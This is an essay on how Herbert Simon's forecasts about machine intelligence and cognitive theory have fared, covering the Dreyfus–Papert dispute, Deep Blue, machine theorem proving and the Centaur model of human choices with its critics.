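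Papert used a pair of equations to answer the objection about circularity. Given x + y = 101 and x − y = 99, one could object that x can't be found without y, or y without x, yet together the equations give 100 and 1. He also pointed to Daniel Bobrow's program for algebra problems stated in English, which was built to interpret a story as a description of relations between quantities. Neither example answers Bar-Hillel, though, because the sentence about the pen, unlike the equations, does not contain all the information needed to interpret it. Papert conceded that ambiguity was a serious practical problem. He thought a truly intelligent system would need a great deal of knowledge, and that the main obstacles to building one were shortages of money and talented people.

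Papert accused Dreyfus of two recurring mistakes. The first was to compare machines with an idealized human. Dreyfus had argued that a machine betting on horses would sometimes fail because it had left out a decisive fact, such as a horse's allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between the jockey and the owner. Papert observed that human bettors miss such facts all the time. The second mistake was to treat a procedure as impossible because Dreyfus could not imagine one. Dreyfus had written that a computer could not interpret the outline drawing of a transparent cube as facing first one way and then the other. Adolfo Guzman already had a program that separated line drawings into solid objects, and Papert said it would be trivial to adapt it to interpret the cube both ways.

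### Do partly matching traces confirm a theory?

Simon had told his MIT audience that traces of GPS often followed students' protocols for minutes at a time. Dreyfus's bibliography lists a RAND paper of May 1961 with the same title as the lecture, but he never quotes it. He aims his criticism at another paper by Newell and Simon, *GPS, a Program that Simulates Human Thought*, which compares one trace with a student's protocol in detail and reports five discrepancies.

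In one of them, the student applied a rule to both halves of an expression at once, while GPS handled each half separately. Newell and Simon suggested that the student might have gone through the separate steps without mentioning them. In another, which was harder to explain, the student decided that an earlier step had been a mistake and went back to correct it. GPS had nothing equivalent. Newell and Simon acknowledged that some mechanism was missing and proposed to give GPS "a little continuous hindsight". Dreyfus compared this to the epicycles that ancient astronomers added to save their theory of the planets. He thought the student had understood what the rule was for, and so could see that one step would merely undo another.

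Dreyfus objected above all to Newell and Simon's conclusion that the comparison showed free human behavior to be the product of a "complex but finite and determinate set of laws". He replied that Galileo could not have announced a law of falling bodies with five exceptions. He accepted parsimony as a reason to choose a working hypothesis, but said that experiments then have to support the hypothesis. When Newell and Simon later cited "a growing body of evidence" that brains and computers use similar elementary processes, he could find no evidence except the programs themselves, whose mismatches were the original difficulty.

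Galileo's law is too strict a standard for a theory of one student's behavior over a few minutes. A program with five known faults may still predict the student's behavior better than any rival, and its inability to look back is a specific fault that a programmer can repair. But Dreyfus was right to distrust a match achieved by adjusting the program to fit the protocol. He also saw that the general power of computers was not evidence for the theory. A computer can simulate a chemical solution settling into equilibrium by solving equations step by step, but nobody infers that the chemicals are solving equations. Similarly, a program might reproduce everything a person does while using a different process.

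Dreyfus recognized that this objection applied only to simulation and left open what he called the weaker claim, that machines might get the same results in their own way. A review of his work in The New York Review of Books attributes this division of the field to Minsky. Papert's reply is concerned only with results. When he discusses how people recognize faces, he asks whether a program could do the same job, possibly by a quite different approach. He doesn't answer the objection about traces, and on his view of the field he hardly needed to. Simon did need an answer, because the third assertion of his lecture depended on those comparisons.

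### The charge against Simon

Dreyfus also suggested that Simon had misled people. According to Dreyfus, Newell, Shaw and Simon kept quiet about chess for three years while their program lost the few games it played. Then, in October 1962, Simon published an article on difficult chess combinations that gave the impression that his chess forecast had almost come true.

Papert called this outrageous, and he was clearly right about the article. It described rules that people, not a computer, could follow to find mating combinations, and Simon explained that he called the rules a program by analogy. Dreyfus complained that Simon had mentioned but not emphasized that the rules covered only attacks made up of continual checks, but Papert counted four places where Simon said so. In February 1963, four months after the article, a RAND report by Newell rated all three best-known chess programs mediocre,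 and Dreyfus quotes that verdict a few pages after his accusation.

Simon was still far too confident. In 1958, when the chess program was not yet fully debugged, he, Newell and Shaw repeated their forecasts about mathematics and music. In a passage that Dreyfus reprints, they added that reaching the required problem-solving power would take "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs. Papert did not defend that statement.

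## How the forecasts and the theory have fared since 1967

When Simon's ten years ran out in November 1967, none of the four forecasts had clearly come true. The chess and mathematics forecasts have since come true, decades late. The music forecast probably has too, though critics never gave a clear verdict. The psychology forecast is hard to judge.

### Chess

The best-known chess program of 1967 was Greenblatt's, which beat Dreyfus. Its tournament rating was roughly 1,400, about the level of an ordinary club player, and a master needed 2,200. In 1968 David Levy, the Scottish champion, bet several researchers that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won the bet.

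IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½ in May 1997, almost thirty years after Simon's deadline. The match was an exhibition, so Kasparov kept his title. It would be pedantic to count this against Simon's forecast, since he had made an exception for rules that barred machines.

Simon commented on the result himself in *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata 1997). In the same paper, the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan attributed the result to brute calculation, at 200 million positions a second. Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata disagreed, because Deep Blue's speed had only doubled since it lost to Kasparov in 1996. They estimated that it followed up four or five replies to each position on average, so looking one move further ahead took four or five times as much work. Doubling the speed therefore let it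 look at most half a move further ahead, too little to explain the improvement that every grandmaster noticed. They credited added chess knowledge instead, above all the ability to recognize different kinds of position and value the pieces accordingly.

This was partly guesswork, because IBM said little about the program's knowledge. It also suited Simon, who had promised search guided by knowledge in 1957. But he and Munakata conceded that Deep Blue's strategy was "not meant to imitate a human". People almost certainly never examine more than 1,000 branches before a move, while Deep Blue examined about 18 billion positions in three minutes. Simon had said much the same of earlier chess programs in a talk reported in *Computer intelligence* (Staples, 1983). So although Deep Blue met his chess forecast, it was useless as a theory of how people play chess.

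### Mathematics and music

By 1967, the closest thing to a new theorem proved by a machine was a lemma about lattices, a kind of algebraic structure. An interactive program called SAM proved the lemma with human guidance, but few would call it important.

A better candidate came in October 1996, when William McCune's program EQP, at Argonne National Laboratory, settled a question that Herbert Robbins had posed in the 1930s. Robbins had asked whether three laws are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of them say that the order and grouping of "or" make no difference. The third is

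¬(¬(x ∨ y) ∨ ¬(x ∨ ¬y)) = x.

This is easy to check in Boolean algebra, but good mathematicians had failed for sixty years to show that everything else in Boolean algebra follows from the three laws. EQP found a proof after searching for about eight days. The theorem was new, but a person had conjectured it, and its importance is debatable.

The results of late 2026 leave much less to argue about. *The Mathocalypse* (Scott Aaronson, October 2026) describes OpenAI's machine proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The result implies that, if P ≠ NP as most researchers believe, no efficient algorithm can improve even slightly on the standard approximations for many optimization problems. In December, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026) reported, an Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, the question of whether every bounded linear operator on a separable infinite-dimensional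 Hilbert space maps some smaller closed subspace, other than zero, into itself. The model constructed an operator that does not. Mathematicians had not known which answer was right, so the model both discovered and proved the result, which fully meets the wording of Simon's forecast, 59 years late.

Simon's forecast for music required the approval of critics, but he had only one friendly judge of the ILLIAC's compositions, and computer composition was still mostly a curiosity in 1967. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon heard three pieces, one by Bach, one by a music theorist imitating Bach, and one by David Cope's program EMI, and picked EMI's as the real Bach. In a 2025 Ipsos survey for the streaming service Deezer, 97 percent of some 9,000 people failed to tell wholly machine-made tracks from human ones. Both results show that listeners are easy to fool, but not that critics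 find "considerable aesthetic value" in the music. The forecast has probably come true in substance, but it is hard to say when.

### Psychology

Most psychological theories in 1967 were neither programs nor statements about programs, and on a strict reading the forecast is still false, though nobody seems to have counted what share of theories fit it. Many social and clinical psychologists still state their theories in ordinary prose and back them with statistics.

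Simon's forecast was roughly right, though some years late, about the branch of psychology that studies learning, memory and decisions. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, used a large collection of experiments from this branch and had access to published scores from specialized cognitive models for 38 of the 46 tasks in their benchmark. Many of these models are a few equations that a computer runs trial by trial. Simon would probably have counted them, since he told Gigerenzer and Goldstein that programs have the same claim to be theories as the equations of physics. His forecast also allowed for "qualitative statements", and from the 1970s onward cognitive psychologists routinely described the mind as storing, encoding and retrieving information, which is the vocabulary of programs.

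### Any work a person can do

The twenty-year forecast, probably due in 1980, failed by a wide margin and is still unmet, though it is much less absurd than it was. According to Infobae (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, while engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work. Change is slower elsewhere. Gallup (November 2026) found that 16 percent of US employees use AI at work daily. Adoption is an imperfect test of what machines can do, but no machine can yet do the whole job of a plumber or a nurse.

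Simon got the order right when he expected machines to match the brain before the eyes and hands. In the 1983 talk, he said it was "much easier to automate a college professor" than a bulldozer operator. He thought the pace of robotics had been exaggerated "a little bit" and that progress would depend mainly on machines learning to pick out patterns in what they saw.

### What Simon and his critics made of the misses

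Simon never regretted his forecasts. *Dangerous Thoughts . . . And Machines With Big Ideas* (1991), a piece about his memoir *Models of My Life* (1991), describes the mood in which he made them. After the Christmas holiday of 1955, he told his students that he and Newell had "invented a thinking machine". When he wrote to Bertrand Russell about the Logic Theorist's proofs, Russell replied that he wished he and Whitehead had known before they wasted ten years doing it by hand.

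According to *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, a short encyclopedia entry, Simon admitted that his chess forecast was wrong by a factor of four, since it took forty years instead of ten. But in his 1998 email to Rapaport he called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He wrote that he would make them again in the same position and for the same reasons, adding, "Some people never seem to learn." It is hard to agree with "highly successful" when all four missed the deadline he had set. Although he had a good sense of what machines would eventually do, he badly underestimated how long it would take.

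Simon's critics often attacked the larger claim, which had no deadline. In 1983 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT, who wrote the early conversation program ELIZA, reviewed a book on Japan's plans for intelligent computers in The New York Review of Books. As an example of an old boast, he quoted the passage about "machines that think, that learn and that create". He called the ambition to cover the whole range of the human mind "as absurd today as it was twenty-five years ago". Weizenbaum was right that little in 1958 had justified the passage, but "absurd" is harder to defend now. Much of his review was about whether people should want such machines, for instance as companions for the old, and no result in chess or mathematics bears on that.

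In his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus argued that the forecasts had failed because researchers wrongly assumed that the mind works on bits of information according to formal rules. In his view, experts mostly see what to do without following any rules. By 1997 Simon had come closer to this view. He and Munakata wrote that recognizing patterns was central to complex tasks, that machines were still far behind people at it, and that "human programming cannot do the job" of supplying the patterns, so machines would have to learn them. Simon still thought that a program could recognize patterns.

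Deep Blue and EQP were search programs in the broad tradition of the Logic Theorist, written largely by hand. The strongest systems since then have mostly been neural networks, which adjust millions or billions of numbers to fit examples or the results of their own practice. AlphaZero learned chess in 2017 by playing itself, starting from the rules alone. Training now supplies the kind of knowledge that people had to write into GPS's table, but in a form that is very hard to read.

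### From GPS to the physical symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Simon published the fullest version of their theory in 1972, in *Human Problem Solving*. By then they had largely moved from GPS to production systems, which are sets of if–then rules that act on whatever is in the solver's short-term memory. One of their main tasks was a sum in which each letter stands for a different digit:

DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where D = 5.

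The right-hand column gives 5 + 5 = 10, so T is 0 and 1 carries. The next column is then L + L + 1, so R is odd. On the far left, 5 + G gives R, perhaps with a carry, so R is more than 5 and must be 7 or 9. In the column where O + E gives O, E must be 0 or 9. T is already 0, so E is 9 and R is 7. A person thinking aloud reveals which column they turn to first, what they forget and where they guess, and Newell and Simon wrote rules to reproduce that sequence of steps for particular people. This was the MIT lecture's method in far more detail, and it had the same weakness, because they fitted the rules to a few people solving a few formal puzzles.

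At MIT, Simon had claimed only that certain programs were theories of how people think when doing certain tasks. In 1976, he and Allen Newell made a much larger claim in their lecture for the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. They proposed that a physical symbol system, which is any machine or organism that manipulates symbols, has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They meant that a large enough system of this kind can be organized to be intelligent, and that anything intelligent, including a person, will turn out to be such a system.

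Neural networks are hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. A language model takes in and produces symbols, but in between it computes with long lists of numbers, most of which nobody assigned a meaning. If those numbers do not count as symbols, the claim that intelligence requires a symbol system looks false, or at least needs an argument that symbols emerge inside the network. If they do count, then as David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau argued in 1994, the hypothesis amounts to little more than the claim that a digital computer can be intelligent. Newell and Simon meant something more specific, and the success of trained networks has counted against it.

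### Centaur, a model trained on human choices

The lecture's third assertion, that a program can be a theory of the person, does not depend on the 1976 hypothesis. The most ambitious recent test of that assertion is Centaur, a language model that Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They took their aim from Newell, who in 1990 called for unified theories of cognition to replace separate theories for separate tasks.

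They first rewrote 160 psychological experiments as plain text, including what each participant saw, chose and learned from the result. The collection, Psych-101, covers about 60,000 participants and 10.7 million choices. They then took Llama 3.1, an existing language model with 70 billion parameters, and added a small set of new ones, equal to 0.15 percent of the total. They trained only the new parameters to predict the next human choice, which took about five days on one processor.

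To score the model, they withheld a tenth of the participants from training and recorded the probability p it gave to each choice those people made. The score is the average of −ln p, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and the specialized cognitive models 0.56. Centaur typically gave the person's choice a probability of about 64 percent, against 57 percent for the specialized models. It beat those models in all but one experiment. It also did better than them when the story changed from spaceships to magic carpets, and when a choice between two slot machines became a choice among three.

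The system's predictions are impressive, but nobody designed it as a theory. Binz and colleagues acknowledge this in their conclusion, where they describe turning the model into a unified theory as the next step.

### Does it use the task, and does it behave like a person?

A model could predict people's choices well merely from their past choices, because people tend to repeat themselves. Xie and Zhu first raised this worry in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, and Liu and Ding (2025) tested it on four tasks in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*. When they removed the instructions, or replaced them with an order always to answer J, Centaur still beat the specialized models on all four tasks. Given only the list of past choices, it still beat them on two.

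Four tasks is a small sample, and they were the four on which Centaur did best. Oh and Gobet ran a broader test on 27 experiments, with eight smaller models trained on the same data. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained as they removed parts of the text. Without the instructions, 84 percent remained. When they also replaced the content of what people saw and were told with vague phrases such as "a shape", the models did worse than guessing. This fall below chance suggests that the strange prompts also distorted the models' predictions, so the test may exaggerate how much the models rely on the content. Even so, the result is hard to explain if the models generally relied on past choices alone.

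Running the model on its own is a tougher test. In the scoring above, Centaur is given what the person did up to that point, so its errors don't carry over to the next trial. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, fed it its own choices instead. In one task, one of two slot machines pays off 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and after fifty trials they swap. People notice and switch. Centaur switched only weakly, and in some runs it kept choosing the same machine to the end. A rule that repeats the last choice would also predict most of people's choices correctly, but it would never switch when run on its own.

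Binz and colleagues had also run Centaur on its own, and reported that on another slot-machine task, the horizon task, it earned about as much as people did and explored in a similar way. Namazova and colleagues used the same task and found that Centaur, unlike people, did not explore more when it had more choices left to make. The two groups measured different things. A model can earn as much as people do without matching their pattern of choices, which is what matters for a theory. Simon's comparisons at MIT were closer to Namazova and colleagues' test, since GPS had to produce its own sequence of steps, including blind alleys.

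### Does predicting behavior explain it?

Bowers and colleagues argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that even if a later model passed all these tests, it would still be unclear what anyone had learned about the mind. They also object that Centaur has none of the basic limits of human thinking. A news report quoted in ArnoldIT's *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025) gives their example that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people manage about seven.

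Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur models behavior without cognition. Several of them work on ACT-R and Soar, programs that descend from the GPS tradition and specify a fixed set of mental mechanisms for every task. A theory of this kind rules out some behavior, such as remembering long lists better than short ones. Centaur could learn to predict people who did this just as readily as real people, if someone trained it on their data.

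The objection seems right about Centaur itself. When Centaur makes a bad prediction, nobody can point to the faulty assumption, as Simon could when a GPS trace departed from a protocol. Oh and Gobet, who had himself published with Simon, reach a similar view from evidence more favorable to such models. They recommend using the models to measure how much of people's behavior is predictable at all, and so how much an actual theory still has to explain.

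Binz and colleagues had already used Centaur in that way. In one experiment, people chose between two products that four experts had rated, some more reliable than others. Another language model suggested that people counted the good ratings and used the best expert to break ties. Written as a program, this strategy fitted the choices better than the three older theories but much worse than Centaur. The researchers found that in the choices only Centaur had predicted, people sided with a reliable expert against the majority. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted mixture, and the new program, which anyone can read, fitted the choices as well as Centaur.

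Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, gave language models nearly all the work of developing and testing theories. Their system, AutoCog, writes rival theories as short programs, designs an experiment on which they disagree, recruits people online, and rewrites the theory that did worse. After five rounds and 250 participants, the error of its best theory had fallen from 0.093 to 0.0097. One of its two final theories was that people weight each expert's opinion by the expert's reliability raised to a power k, which varies from person to person. Suppose an expert who is right 90 percent of the time prefers product A, while two others, at 80 and 70 percent, prefer B. Someone with k = 1 compares 0.9 with 0.8 + 0.7 and chooses B. Someone with k = 4 compares about 0.656 with 0.410 + 0.240 and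 narrowly favors A. By varying k, the theory can describe both people who count votes and people who follow the best expert.

This is a theory in Simon's "completely literal sense", and it still has the old difficulty with traces. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) warns that automated search can produce different programs whose behavior is indistinguishable. A choice between A and B reveals very little about how someone decided. Simon's students, by contrast, talked while they worked, and a protocol of what they said can distinguish two programs that reach the same answer.
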